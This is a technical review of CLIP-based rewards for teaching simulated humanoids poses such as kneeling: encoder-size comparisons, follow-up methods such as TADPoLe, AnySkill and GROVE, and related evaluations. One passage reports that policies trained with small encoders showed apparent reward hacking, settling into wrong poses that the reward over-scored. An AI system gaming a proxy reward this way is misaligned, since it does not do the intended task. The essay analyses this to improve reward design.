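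Laidlaw and colleagues use their bound to justify penalising a policy for straying from the reference during training. The penalty suits tasks where a decent policy already exists, but an untrained humanoid rarely kneels, so keeping it close to its initial behaviour would prevent it from learning the pose. Checking the highest-scoring frames in the labelled set is more practical, and would reveal the odd pose if it is there. After training, a person can label frames from the new policy, add them to the set and recompute the distance. This requires a training run, but it tests the reward on the poses that the policy found.

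## What the comparison of encoder sizes showed

Rocamonde and colleagues compared four CLIP encoders on one pose, kneeling. They measured the EPIC distance between each encoder's scores and a person's labels, then trained the humanoid with two seeds per encoder and rated the results from video.

The smallest encoder, RN50, is OpenAI's original CLIP with a ResNet-50 as its image encoder. The other three come from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduced CLIP and then trained larger versions of it. *Large Scale OpenCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022) gives the sizes of ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, and *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* (Wortsman, 2023) gives the size of ViT-bigG-14.

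| Encoder | Parameters | Image-text pairs in the training set | Pairs seen in training, with repeats | Success at kneeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | about 100 million | 400 million | about 13 billion | 0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 428 million | about 2 billion | 32 billion | 0% |
| ViT-H-14 | 986 million | about 2 billion | 32 billion | 0% |
| ViT-bigG-14 | 2,540 million | about 2 billion | about 39 billion | 100% |

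The EPIC distance fell much more gradually, from roughly 0.6 for RN50 to roughly 0.4 for ViT-bigG-14, which corresponds to a rise in correlation with the human labels from about 0.28 to about 0.68. Rocamonde and colleagues found that the distance falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by about 0.14. At that rate, the step from RN50 to ViT-L-14 would lower the distance by about 0.09, the next step by 0.05 and the last by 0.06. The step that took success from 0% to 100% was therefore not unusually large by this measure.

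Goal-baseline regularization lowered the distance for all four encoders and helped the small ones most. Rocamonde and colleagues do not report training a robot with ViT-H-14 and regularization, which could have shown whether the lower distance was enough to make it kneel.

Two seeds are very few for a result of 0%. Even if half of all training runs with ViT-H-14 produced a kneeling robot, two runs would both fail a quarter of the time. The rater may also have watched only one policy per encoder, because the researchers describe the ratings for the four encoders as computed in the same way as those for the eight poses, where they picked the saved copy of the policy with the highest CLIP reward across all seeds. If ViT-H-14 gives some wrong pose too high a score, training would favor that pose, and selecting by reward would then favor the copy that does it best. Using ViT-bigG-14 to select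 among the copies trained with ViT-H-14 would show whether any had learned to kneel.

### How a smooth gain can produce a sudden jump

A policy earns the most reward by getting into the highest-scoring pose it can hold and staying there. The important measure for kneeling is therefore the margin between its score and that of the best alternative pose the robot can hold, which might be a deep squat or a half-finished kneel with the knees off the floor.

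The margins in this table are invented. The humanoid's discount factor is 0.95, so the weights on all the rewards in an episode add up to about 20, and holding a pose from the start is worth about 20 times its score.

| Encoder | Kneeling score minus best rival's score | Difference in return | Pose the best policy holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | −0.010 | −0.20 | Rival |
| ViT-L-14 | −0.004 | −0.08 | Rival |
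| ViT-H-14 | −0.001 | −0.02 | Rival |
| ViT-bigG-14 | +0.003 | +0.06 | Kneeling |

Each encoder raises kneeling's reward margin over the rival pose by 0.003 to 0.006 compared with the encoder before it. The first two increases don't affect success, because the rival pose still gets the higher reward. The third makes the margin positive, and the best policy switches from the rival pose to kneeling. A rater who sees only the trained robots can't tell a margin of −0.010 from one of −0.001. The EPIC distance is an average, so it reflects every increase but doesn't show when kneeling overtakes its rival.

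In practice, the robot may not switch from squatting to kneeling exactly when kneeling starts to score higher. Suppose standing scores 0.200 and a squat scores 0.250. The robot needs 10 steps to reach the squat and 20 to kneel, and it receives the standing score until it arrives. Because later rewards count for less, kneeling has to score about 0.284 to be the better choice. If the robot passes through the squat on its way to kneeling, it receives the squat's score before it kneels, so kneeling only has to score higher than the squat.

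Some evidence supports this account. When the team announced the work, they said that early experiments with smaller CLIP models had produced behaviour that looked like reward hacking, and that it disappeared with bigger models. A humanoid would appear to be reward hacking if it settled on a pose other than the intended one because the smaller model scored that pose highly.

Another possibility is that ViT-H-14 scores kneeling highest, but by too little for the learning algorithm to find the pose among the noise. The score comparison suggested earlier for crossed arms could distinguish these two explanations. Here it would compare ViT-H-14's scores for the robot trained with it, which failed to kneel, with its scores for the frames labelled as kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues posted sample videos for all four encoders on their project page, but they don't give these scores.

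They call the change between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14 a "sharp phase transition" and say that the exact point at which a robot starts to learn is hard to predict. Part of the sharpness may come from the pass mark, but the raw ratings also differ starkly between the two encoders.

The spacing of the encoder sizes is a bigger limitation. ViT-bigG-14 has 2.6 times as many parameters as ViT-H-14, and the comparison included no encoder between them. OpenCLIP had one of intermediate size, ViT-g-14, with about 1.37 billion parameters. Testing it would have narrowed down where the change happens or shown an intermediate success rate.

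### Does the result extend to the other poses?

Rocamonde and colleagues claim the same result for raised arms, the lotus position and the splits, but they did not test these poses with the smaller encoders. If the margin explains the jump, there is little reason to expect the same threshold for every pose, because the reward must distinguish each one from a different set of similar poses.

Raised arms might need only a small encoder, because they change the outline of the body. The lotus position might need a larger one if ordinary cross-legged sitting doesn't count as lotus. Even ViT-bigG-14 was apparently not enough for crossed arms.

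The comparison shows only that, with these colours, this camera, this prompt and these training settings, the humanoid learned to kneel with rewards from ViT-bigG-14 but not with rewards from the three smaller encoders, in two runs each. This is still useful, because it means that a failure with a small CLIP model doesn't rule out the method.

### What else changed along with size

RN50 differs from the other three encoders in architecture and training data as well as size. Its image encoder is a convolutional network, which builds features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The others are vision transformers, which split the picture into squares and combine information across all of them. RN50 was trained on OpenAI's own dataset, while the OpenCLIP encoders were trained on LAION-2B, which is about five times larger. Testing a convolutional encoder trained on LAION-2B would help separate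 the effects of architecture and training data. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists a very large one called ConvNeXt-XXLarge.

The cleanest comparison is between ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, because both are vision transformers trained on 32 billion examples from LAION-2B with similar batch sizes (79,000 to 86,000 for one and 79,000 for the other). The larger model had a lower EPIC distance, which is decent evidence that size improves the scores, but the robot did not learn to kneel with either model.

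Success did change between ViT-H-14 and ViT-bigG-14, but so did the training recipe. Wortsman doubled the batch size to 160,000 and used patch dropout, which hides half of each picture's squares during training to save computation. Wortsman then did three shorter runs on complete pictures, one of them on a subset of LAION-2B filtered for attractive images, with near-duplicates removed. The final encoder uses the average of the weights from these three runs.

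These last stages raised accuracy on ImageNet from 79.07% after the main run to 80.1%. The three shorter runs reached between 79.2% and 79.45%, and averaging their weights produced the rest of the gain. ViT-H-14 scored 78.0%, so about half of the gap between the two encoders appeared only after the main run. Nobody has tested whether those stages also helped with kneeling.

The recipe also affects how to read the plot of EPIC distance against size. Its caption refers to training compute, but the axis shows the number of parameters. ViT-bigG-14's image encoder has 2.9 times as many parameters as ViT-H-14's, but hiding half the squares roughly halved the work per picture. Including the shorter runs on complete pictures, ViT-bigG-14 took only about twice as much computation to train. If the axis showed compute, the last two points would be closer together.

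Training data can matter as much as size. In *EVA-CLIP*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested many CLIP encoders on recognising human actions from a single video frame, which is probably closer to judging a pose than ImageNet is. OpenCLIP's ViT-L-14 averaged 60.2% across four video datasets, and its ViT-H-14 averaged 65.3%. OpenAI's ViT-L-14, which has the same architecture and size as OpenCLIP's but was trained on different images, averaged 65.7%. Changing the data and training recipe therefore raised the average slightly more than doubling the size did. Rocamonde and colleagues used the OpenCLIP version, so their result for ViT-L-14 may not hold for every encoder of that size.

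The text encoder grew too, from 124 million parameters in ViT-L-14 to 354 million and then 695 million. Sun and colleagues suspect that text encoder size matters more for matching pictures with captions than for classifying pictures, but *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) warns that a larger text encoder can be a disadvantage. The humanoid's reward depends on both encoders, so the kneeling comparison can't show which one caused the difference.

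The EPIC distances may also favour ViT-bigG-14, because all the labelled frames came from a robot trained with that model's rewards. This choice of frames does not affect the success rates.

The success rates depend on the scene. The test of colours and cameras probably used ViT-bigG-14. If so, the simulator's original picture removed most of the largest encoder's advantage. In the invented example, ViT-H-14 would also have worked if a change of scene had added 0.002 to the margin. Rocamonde and colleagues did not try different scenes with the smaller encoders, so a smaller encoder might be enough for kneeling with a closer camera or better lighting.

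They also chose the training settings in early experiments on kneeling, and they don't say which encoder they used. Encoders differ in how widely their scores are spread, and settings that suit one spread may suit another less well. If the early experiments used ViT-bigG-14, the smaller encoders may have been at a disadvantage.

### The largest public CLIP in October 2023

Rocamonde and colleagues repeatedly describe ViT-bigG-14 as the largest publicly available CLIP model. That was true when LAION, the group behind the training data, released it in January 2023, but no longer true when the humanoid paper came out in October. In March, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had published the EVA-CLIP family, which includes encoders with 4.7 and 5.0 billion parameters. Hugging Face (2023) records the upload of the 4.7-billion-parameter weights on March 21.

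The EVA-CLIP family also includes a small encoder that performs about as well as ViT-bigG-14 on standard tests. Sun and colleagues report these figures:

| Encoder | Parameters | ImageNet | Actions from one video frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 1.0 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG-14 | 2.5 billion | 80.1% | 67.9% |
| EVA-02-CLIP-L/14+ | 0.43 billion | 80.4% | 67.7% |
| EVA-02-CLIP-E/14 | 4.7 billion | 81.9% | 70.6% |
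| EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ | 5.0 billion | 82.0% | 71.4% |

EVA-02-CLIP-L/14+ has a sixth of ViT-bigG-14's parameters, but it takes larger images, 336 pixels on each side instead of 224. Its image encoder also started from pretrained weights, and that pretraining included filling in hidden parts of images. Sun and colleagues believe this kind of pretraining helps an encoder capture geometry and structure, which sounds useful for judging poses, though they did not test it on poses.

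This small encoder would be a good test of what drives the kneeling result. The straight line through the four original encoders predicts an EPIC distance of about 0.51 for a model of its size, well into the range where training failed, but its benchmark results are level with those of ViT-bigG-14. If the robot learned to kneel with it, encoder quality would matter more than the number of parameters; if not, benchmark accuracy would look like a poor guide to pose rewards.

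Larger encoders have appeared since. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) scales the same approach to 18 billion parameters, with public weights. It reaches 83.8% on ImageNet and averages 80.7% over 27 image classification benchmarks, a fairly small gain over the 78.7% average of EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+, which has less than a third as many parameters.

Encoders of the same size can also differ in training. Hugging Face's *Model card for ViT-bigG-14-CLIPA-336-datacomp1B* describes a version of ViT-bigG-14 trained on DataComp-1B, another large collection of image-text pairs. Comparing it with the 2023 encoder would help show how much the data and training recipe matter at a fixed size. Judging by its name, it takes pictures 336 pixels wide, which gives a grid of 24 by 24 squares. The finer grid might help with crossed arms.

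### Later tests on simulated bodies

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the kneeling experiment with any of these larger or better-trained encoders. The most similar later tests use different bodies, tasks or training methods.

Luo and colleagues added the CLIP encoder ViT-H-14, which had failed at kneeling, to the HumanoidBench rewards. With it, average return over three seeds rose from 577 to 729 on the standing task and from 257 to 654 on the simpler balancing task. Neither average reached the benchmark's success threshold of 800, and individual runs varied a lot. On the simpler sitting task, average return fell from 822 to 294. These results fit the idea that the encoder a robot needs depends on the pose.

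The same researchers also compared two sizes of ViCLIP, the video encoder in their own method.

| Task | ViCLIP-B (150 million) | ViCLIP-L (428 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 918 ± 31 | 919 ± 29 |
| Running | 517 ± 383 | 749 ± 57 |
| Sliding | 779 ± 25 | 735 ± 143 |
| Sitting (harder version) | 690 ± 234 | 757 ± 109 |

The larger encoder is ahead on three of the four tasks, which Luo and colleagues read as confirmation that larger models work better. That seems generous, because the difference on standing is less than one point and, with three seeds per encoder, the others are small compared with the variation between runs. The larger encoder may be more reliable on running and sitting, where the smaller one's results varied widely. There is no sign of a jump like the one in kneeling, but the robots also received the task's own reward, which would make a jump less likely.

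*RLZero* tests the SigLIP encoder as a reward for a two-dimensional humanoid in poses such as praying, a headstand and a plank. The policies learned only from a fixed set of past movements, and a generative model judged them from video. Two learning algorithms used the SigLIP reward, and neither was clearly better. *RLZero*'s own method beat one of them in 16 of 20 comparisons on praying, lunges, headstands and planks.

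*RLZero* also uses SigLIP, but to match frames of a generated video with stored pictures of the robot, so it compares images with images. The result suggests that a picture of the goal may help more than a better encoder, although *RLZero* also trains its policies differently. The judge only chose which of two policies looked better, so the numbers don't measure how often the SigLIP reward produced a correct pose.

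Newer encoders have at most a modest lead on simple recognition tests. Tang and Chandy Jacob trained classifiers to tell sitting from walking or running in photographs. MetaCLIP 2 got 92.8% right and OpenCLIP 88.1%, but an ordinary image model with no text encoder got 90.0%. A reward for crossed arms requires much finer distinctions than these.

### Choosing an encoder today

ViT-bigG-14 is the safest starting point for anyone repeating the 2023 set-up because it is the only one of the four models known to have worked for training a humanoid to kneel there, though it isn't necessarily the best choice. If computing time is short, EVA-02-CLIP-L/14+ is worth trying first. Its image encoder, which accounts for nearly all the computation in scoring, has 304 million parameters, compared with 1,845 million in ViT-bigG-14's. Its larger pictures contain 2.25 times as many squares, which offsets part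 of the saving, but it should still need less than half the computation per frame.

The larger EVA-02-CLIP-E/14+ would need about 2.4 times as much computation per frame as ViT-bigG-14. EVA-CLIP-18B would need roughly ten times as much, if most of its parameters are in the image encoder. A run that takes a day with ViT-bigG-14 could take more than a week with EVA-CLIP-18B, which is hard to justify without some sign that the larger encoder scores the pose better.

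Scoring a few hundred labelled frames with each candidate can give that sign before any training, as long as the frames use the colours and camera planned for training. The most useful number is the margin between the scores of the wanted pose and its highest-scoring rival, since a candidate can have a good EPIC distance and still score a rival above the wanted pose.

If a robot trained with a small encoder ends up in an unexpected pose, every candidate encoder can score frames of that pose within minutes. A larger encoder may rank the wanted pose above the unexpected one, or the small encoder may do so after a change of colours or with some goal-baseline regularization. It makes sense to try changing the colours or the regularization first, since these take less compute, and to train at least four or five seeds before concluding that an encoder is too small.

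## Using the reward on other simulated humanoids

Rocamonde and colleagues tested their CLIP reward on a single humanoid. The closest test by another group is in *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024), which used the CLIP reward as a baseline for its own reward, TADPoLe, on a different humanoid from DeepMind's Control Suite.

Luo and colleagues kept the ViT-bigG-14 encoder but changed most of the rest of the setup. They used TD-MPC, an algorithm that learns to predict the effects of its actions and plans a few steps ahead. Episodes lasted 300 steps instead of 100, and each run lasted 2 million steps instead of 10 million. The prompts described "a person" instead of "a humanoid robot", and the scene had green grass and a blue sky. They also evaluated the last saved policy instead of the one with the highest CLIP reward.

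The Control Suite has a built-in reward for standing, which depends on how straight the spine is. The other poses have none, so Luo and colleagues paid 25 people to watch one video per pose and say whether it matched the prompt. The table also includes LIV, a reward from a CLIP-based model with extra training, and Text2Reward, in which a language model (here GPT-3.5) writes the reward as code.

| Reward used for training | Standing score | Lotus accepted | Splits accepted | Kneeling accepted |
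|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-bigG-14 | 247 ± 17 | 52% | 64% | 48% |
| TADPoLe | 254 ± 9 | 60% | 84% | 64% |
| LIV | 11 | 28% | 88% | 4% |
| Text2Reward | 11 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Built-in reward | 288 ± 5 | – | – | – |

In tests with five seeds, a robot trained to stand with the CLIP reward scored 86% as high as one trained with the built-in reward. That is a good result for a reward that depends only on pictures.

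Luo and colleagues count a pose as learned if a majority of the raters accept it, so the lotus position passed with 13 votes and kneeling failed with 12. A one-vote difference is too small to show that only the lotus position carried over to the new body. The 95% Wilson interval for kneeling's acceptance rate runs from 30% to 67%, and it covers only differences between raters watching the same video. Another training run might have produced a better or worse kneel.

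The 48% and the 100% from 2023 also measure different things. In 2023 one person accepted every episode, whereas here about half of 25 people accepted a single video. These raters had no training and were asked only whether the video matched the prompt. They disagreed about TADPoLe's videos too, probably in part because they had different ideas of what counts as kneeling.

There is some doubt about which encoder Luo and colleagues used. They call it ViT-bigG-14 but give its size as about 1.3 billion parameters, roughly half the real figure. This is most likely an error in the reported size. However, the figure is close to the size of ViT-g-14, the intermediate encoder missing from the kneeling comparison. If they loaded that model by mistake, their results apply to a smaller encoder.

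They did not report results for crossed arms or standing on one leg. Standing on one leg would be especially interesting to test on DeepMind's humanoid because it has ankle joints and Gymnasium's doesn't.

The CLIP reward did worse on non-human bodies. Four of the 25 raters accepted its video of a standing dog, compared with 21 for TADPoLe's. Luo and colleagues also tried 12 robot-arm tasks, such as closing a window, in which the arm received a separate reward for success. With that reward alone, the arm succeeded in 50.6% of attempts on average. Adding the CLIP reward lowered this to 20.8%, while adding TADPoLe's instead lowered it to 42.2%.

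### A reward from an image generator

TADPoLe replaces CLIP with the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.1. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, guided by a text description of what each image should show. TADPoLe uses this ability to score a frame instead of generating a new one.

1. The program renders the frame and adds random noise, ε.
2. The diffusion model predicts the noise once with the prompt, giving ε₁, and once without it, giving ε₀.
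3. The program computes an alignment term, A = ‖ε₁ − ε₀‖².
4. It also computes a reconstruction term, B = ‖ε₀ − ε‖² − ‖ε₁ − ε‖², which is positive if the prompt made the prediction more accurate.

The reward is

r = symlog(2000·A) + symlog(200·B),

where symlog(x) is log(1 + |x|) with the sign of x, and keeps large values from dominating.

A relies on Luo and colleagues' hypothesis that the prompt changes the prediction more when the noisy picture contains something that fits it. If a kneeling body is still faintly visible, for example, the word "kneeling" should shift the prediction towards a clearer kneeling body. A prompt that clashes with the picture could in principle also change the prediction a lot, but B should help in that case because the change would make the prediction less accurate.

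The two predictions are similar if the picture has too little noise, because the model can clean it up without the prompt, or too much, because nothing recognisable is left. For poses, Luo and colleagues used noise levels between 400 and 500 on a scale of 1,000.

More raters accepted TADPoLe's lotus position, splits and kneeling than the same poses produced with the CLIP reward, but the gaps are only two, five and four votes out of 25. When asked which video looked more natural, 62.5% preferred TADPoLe's for the lotus position and the splits, and 70.8% for kneeling. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per pose, and with so few, none differs significantly from an even split.

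The standing scores are also too close to show which reward is better, and Luo and colleagues chose TADPoLe's weights, 2000 and 200, partly by how well the humanoid stood. The plain CLIP reward has no weights to tune. TADPoLe also gives the same pose a different score each time the program draws new noise, and Luo and colleagues warn that training can therefore produce different behaviour from the same prompt.

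TADPoLe produced hands on hips, a pose that had succeeded in only 64 of 100 episodes in 2023. Pictures from training with "a person standing with hands on hips" show the humanoid on its feet after 1.5 million steps and with its hands on its hips by 2 million. These pictures are the only evidence, as Luo and colleagues report no rating for the pose and no run with the CLIP reward for comparison. The better result could therefore come from the reward, the body or the learning algorithm.

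The kneeling pictures show why a written criterion helps. The robot first knelt on all fours, which would pass the 2023 criterion because that requires both knees on the floor. It ended up on one knee, which would fail the criterion even though most people would call it kneeling.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses the text encoder from OpenCLIP's ViT-H-14, one of the CLIP models whose rewards failed to teach kneeling in 2023. If TADPoLe's kneel counts as a success, that text encoder probably represents "kneeling" well enough, and ViT-H-14's failure more likely comes from its image encoder or the match between its two encoders. This is weak evidence, because a diffusion model uses the text encoder's output differently than CLIP does.

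For walking, Luo and colleagues used a video diffusion model in the same way. Over five seeds, the humanoid trained with this model scored 146 on the built-in walking reward, compared with 26 when trained on similarity scores from the video encoder ViCLIP and 275 when trained on the built-in reward itself. The humanoid trained with ViCLIP learned to take steps, but sideways and with a lopsided posture.

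### A small encoder that taught the splits

LIV produced the most widely accepted splits in the test, with 22 votes to 16 for ViT-bigG-14, which has about 25 times as many parameters. According to *LIV* (2023), the model uses CLIP's architecture with a ResNet-50 image encoder and starts from CLIP's weights, so it is the same size as RN50, the smallest encoder in the kneeling comparison.

LIV was further trained on EpicKitchen, a set of 90,000 first-person video clips of people doing kitchen tasks. One part of its loss is CLIP's contrastive loss, which matches the last frame of a clip with its description. The other part trains the encoder so that frames become steadily more similar to the goal as the person completes the task, which makes this similarity suitable as a reward.

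Luo and colleagues describe their LIV model as fine-tuned on robot demonstrations, but *LIV* says that the pretrained model was not trained on any robot data. The code released by Ma, Kumar and colleagues (2023) loads the pretrained model by default, so Luo and colleagues probably used that one. Fine-tuning on robot demonstrations would not have changed the model's size.

Rocamonde and colleagues say the humanoid could learn four poses, including the splits, only with the largest CLIP model. LIV's result on the splits contradicts that claim, unless its extra training means it no longer counts as a CLIP model. LIV failed at kneeling, where it got one vote, which agrees with the 2023 result for RN50. The encoder size a robot needs may therefore depend on the pose, as the account based on reward margins predicts.

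LIV's robot may have appeared to do the splits only because it tended to end up sitting with its legs apart, whatever the prompt was. Most people would accept that pose as the splits, and a few might accept it as the lotus position. The robot scored only 11 at standing, so it probably spent most of the standing episodes on the ground. Showing raters the lotus and kneeling videos and asking whether the robot is doing the splits would test this explanation. Training with the original RN50 on the splits prompt would show whether the kitchen videos were necessary.

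### Choosing among human movements

A policy trained from scratch can use any pose the body can reach, including ones no person would adopt. *AnySkill* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed much of this freedom by splitting the problem into two stages.

In the first stage, a low-level controller learns to move like a person from 93 motion-capture clips, which include walking, dancing, kicks and gestures. A second network learns to tell the controller's movements from the recorded ones, and the controller gets more reward the harder they are to tell apart. Each kind of movement has a code, z, of 64 numbers. This stage took four days on one GPU, but the same controller works for every later instruction.

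In the second stage, a new policy learns to follow one sentence. It chooses a code six times a second, and the controller turns the code into joint movements. The policy's reward is

r = w₁ · cos(picture, sentence) + w₂ · exp(−4‖z − ẑ‖),

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and ẑ is a code drawn at random from those of the recorded movements. The first term is the CLIP similarity, and the second keeps the policy near movements that the controller has learned. Training takes about 2.2 hours per sentence.

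AnySkill used OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, which has about 150 million parameters. Its size is between those of RN50 and ViT-L-14, both of which failed to teach kneeling. Twenty-four raters gave AnySkill an average of 6.16 out of 10 for task completion on five instructions, including "raise two arms" and "sit down, bent torso, legs folded at knees". AvatarCLIP and MotionCLIP, two earlier methods that use CLIP to generate human motion, averaged 4.29 and 3.16.

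A small encoder may be enough here because the controller rules out many of the odd poses that could otherwise score higher than the right one. This is a guess, since Cui and colleagues did not compare encoder sizes. The average of 6 out of 10 is also not a success rate, and one instruction could have failed completely without the average showing it. The method also loses some of the advantage of a reward that needs only a sentence, because the humanoid may not be able to reach a pose far from anything in the 93 clips.

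Two other changes made a large difference. Cui and colleagues usually restarted an episode if the CLIP similarity had dropped eight times in a row, and without this the rating fell to 5.05. They also had GPT-4 rewrite vague instructions as short descriptions of a single pose, such as "left leg forward, right leg retreats" for "kick", and without this the rating was 3.06.

That is a stronger case for careful wording than the photograph tests described earlier, in which descriptions of the body lowered CLIP's accuracy. The original instructions may explain the difference. "Sitting" is already clear, so more detail adds little, while "do yoga" covers dozens of poses, and a policy can drift between them. The three poses that fell short in 2023 already had specific prompts, so more detailed wording might not help them.

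Cui and colleagues also compared their reward with the 2023 VLM-RM reward by using each in AnySkill. Theirs scored 6.16 for task completion and the VLM-RM reward scored 3.15. However, they describe the VLM-RM reward as a version that adjusts the text's embedding to remove details of the agent. That sounds like goal-baseline regularization, which Rocamonde and colleagues left out of their main results, so the lower score may not apply to the reward they used there. Without this regularization, the VLM-RM reward is the same as the main term in AnySkill's own reward.

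The comparison is therefore better evidence about the optional correction than about CLIP similarity. It suggests that the correction can do harm even with a small encoder, although in 2023 it helped small encoders most. Cui and colleagues don't report the correction's strength, α, and a badly chosen value could explain the result.

### Adding code and replacing the renderer

*GROVE* (2025), the follow-up to AnySkill, adds a second source of reward and removes the need to render images during training. A language model, GPT-o1-preview, writes a reward function from the instruction and a list of the body's joints. The total reward is a weighted sum of this function's output and a CLIP similarity. If the CLIP similarity falls eight times in a row and ends below 0.1, the language model writes a new function.

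Reward code can specify exact distances but still fail to capture what an instruction means. For "boxing with two arms", GPT-o1-preview wrote a reward that is highest when both hands are close to the torso and to each other, which rewards a boxer's guard but not a punch. An image-based score might correct this if frames with an extended arm match "boxing" better than frames of the guard.

For the CLIP part of the reward, Cui and colleagues trained a small network called Pose2CLIP. They collected 1.7 million frames of body poses, mostly from motion capture, and rendered each pose from five angles with realistic textures and lighting. They encoded the five images with CLIP's ViT-B/32 and averaged the embeddings. Pose2CLIP learned to predict this average from the angles of 15 joints. It has 2.9 million parameters, so it runs far faster than rendering a pose and encoding the images.

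Averaging over five camera angles should also make the score less dependent on the viewpoint, which might help with crossed arms. But the network's input doesn't include the body's height, so a body kneeling on the floor gets the same score as one in mid-air with the same joint angles. Gravity in the simulator limits how far a policy can exploit this.

In a test of Pose2CLIP, 25 people rated how well poses matched descriptions. The test measured how closely each method's scores agreed with their ratings.

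| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| CLIP on the simulator's own pictures | 0.37 |
| The same with the VLM-RM adjustment to the text | 0.36 |
| CLIP on realistic pictures | 0.49 |
| Pose2CLIP | 0.48 |

More realistic pictures helped and the text adjustment did not, which fits both the 2023 test of colours and the AnySkill comparison. The size of the scores is hard to interpret, though. They come from

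1 − √Σ(M − H)² / √Σ(M² + H²),

where M holds the method's scores and H the human ratings, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 for each description. Two unrelated tables of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.5 on this measure. If most human ratings were low, as seems likely when most poses don't fit a given description, the chance level would be lower. Without knowing that level, readers can use the scores to rank the methods but not to judge how good the best one is.

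The main results come from tests with five new instructions, such as "conduct the orchestra", and a low-level controller of the same type as AnySkill's. Thirty people rated how well the robot completed each instruction.

| Reward | Task completion (0 to 10) | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP on simulator pictures | 6.11 | 59 minutes |
| CLIP on simulator pictures, plus code | 6.95 | 47 minutes |
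| Code written once | 6.62 | 20 minutes |
| Code rewritten when needed | 6.65 | 19 minutes |
| Pose2CLIP | 6.79 | 16 minutes |
| Pose2CLIP, plus code written once | 7.27 | 7 minutes |
| Pose2CLIP, plus code rewritten when needed (GROVE) | 7.92 | 7 minutes |

*GROVE*'s headline claim of training "8.4× faster" matches 59 minutes divided by 7, so the baseline is CLIP on rendered pictures, the slowest option in the table. GROVE is 2.7 times as fast as rewritten code alone and 2.3 times as fast as Pose2CLIP alone. Most of the gain comes from replacing the renderer and encoder, which cuts the time from 59 minutes to 16.

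The 7 minutes also exclude the eight hours needed to train Pose2CLIP and the time to render its training pictures. Saving 52 minutes per instruction makes up for the eight hours of training after about ten instructions, not counting the rendering.

Code alone, which used no pictures, was rated higher than CLIP on simulator pictures. In Luo and colleagues' tests a year earlier, language-model code had failed on every humanoid task. GPT-o1-preview is much stronger than GPT-3.5, and GROVE's controller could already keep the body upright, so the code only had to describe the action. The combination of code and CLIP was still rated higher than either alone, though *GROVE* gives no error margins for these ratings.

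Cui and colleagues also compared GROVE with VLM-RM on a humanoid learning to bow, this time without a pretrained controller. VLM-RM took 411 minutes. It scored 1.66 out of 10 for task completion with the original textures, and improved textures again helped the CLIP reward considerably, raising the score to 3.48. GROVE scored 6.28 in 47 minutes with the original textures. The instruction was to bow "at a right angle", which favours GROVE because code can measure the torso's angle directly.

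*GROVE* reports only a training curve for the folded-arms pose, which failed completely in 2023. Each part of the reward rises faster when both are used than when it is used alone, but the curve doesn't show whether the robot folded its arms.

### What text-driven humanoids use now

Most recent systems that move a humanoid in response to a sentence learn from recordings of people paired with descriptions, and CLIP similarity to a rendered image is no longer central to them. *Commanding Humanoid by Free-form Language* (2025) trains a model on such pairs, then improves it with reinforcement learning, using rewards that include physical terms.

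These systems often still use CLIP, but to encode the instruction. In *SCRIPT* (2026), CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into an input for the policy. Two earlier systems, PDP and UniPhys, compress the whole sentence into a single CLIP embedding. *SCRIPT* argues that this can blur individual words, so it adds separate features for each piece of the text. The 2023 reward also uses a single embedding, which has to represent the phrase "with its arms crossed" along with the rest of the prompt.

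With a motion dataset, a system can also measure how well a humanoid's motion matches text without using images. *From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills* (2026) does this for pairs of interacting humanoids. It keeps the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 but replaces the image encoder with a network that takes in the positions, orientations and speeds of 24 body parts over time. This network can represent movement and avoids the problems of colour, camera and hidden limbs. But it has to learn from recorded motion, so it may handle an unusual pose worse than a model trained on billions of web images.

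Other researchers use generative VLMs as critics. In *Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025), a VLM takes a video of a simulated body with muscles and describes what is wrong with its movement, and a language model then rewrites the reward code. Generative models are slow, but such a critic needs to run only occasionally. *Reward-Zero* reports about 5 milliseconds per frame for CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 2 seconds for captioning with a VLM. At those speeds, processing the 10 million frames of one 2023 run would take 14 hours with CLIP and about 230 days with captioning.

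In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate short clips of a walking humanoid once every 200,000 steps. All four VLMs they tested gave higher ratings to jerkier movement, with an average correlation of 0.66, perhaps because the models associate large limb movements with confidence. Because the ratings are so infrequent, each one counts towards every step until the next, whatever the robot is doing, so it can't teach a particular pose. Removing the rating from the full system made no measurable difference.

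Later work still uses the similarity between pictures and text, both as a signal that takes little compute and as a baseline. *Reward-Zero* uses it by default, with an encoder as small as AnySkill's. In *MVR*, Luo and colleagues used VLM-RM as a baseline for their HumanoidBench tests. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) reuses the textures and camera angle of the 2023 scene to teach arm poses, such as a T-pose, to Gymnasium's humanoid, but the goal is a short sequence of pictures instead of a sentence.

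## Whether better vision-language models make better rewards

Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger and more capable VLMs to overcome most of the limits they ran into. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The failures they saw came from limits of current VLMs.
2. Larger VLMs have fewer such limits, so their scores agree more closely with human judgement.
3. A reward that agrees more closely with human judgement produces a better policy.

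If all of this is right, people will be able to train agents on a growing range of tasks just by describing them.

The claim that the VLM caused the failures has the weakest support. The abstract calls the failures "all related to known capability limitations of current VLMs", but the same paper suggests that the robot may have failed to stand on one leg because of its round feet, which no VLM can fix. For crossed arms, the claim is still a conjecture. The best evidence that the VLM was at fault is that recolouring the scene was enough to make kneeling far more reliable.

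The comparison of four encoders supports the other two premises, but only for kneeling.

### A similar result in a simulated house

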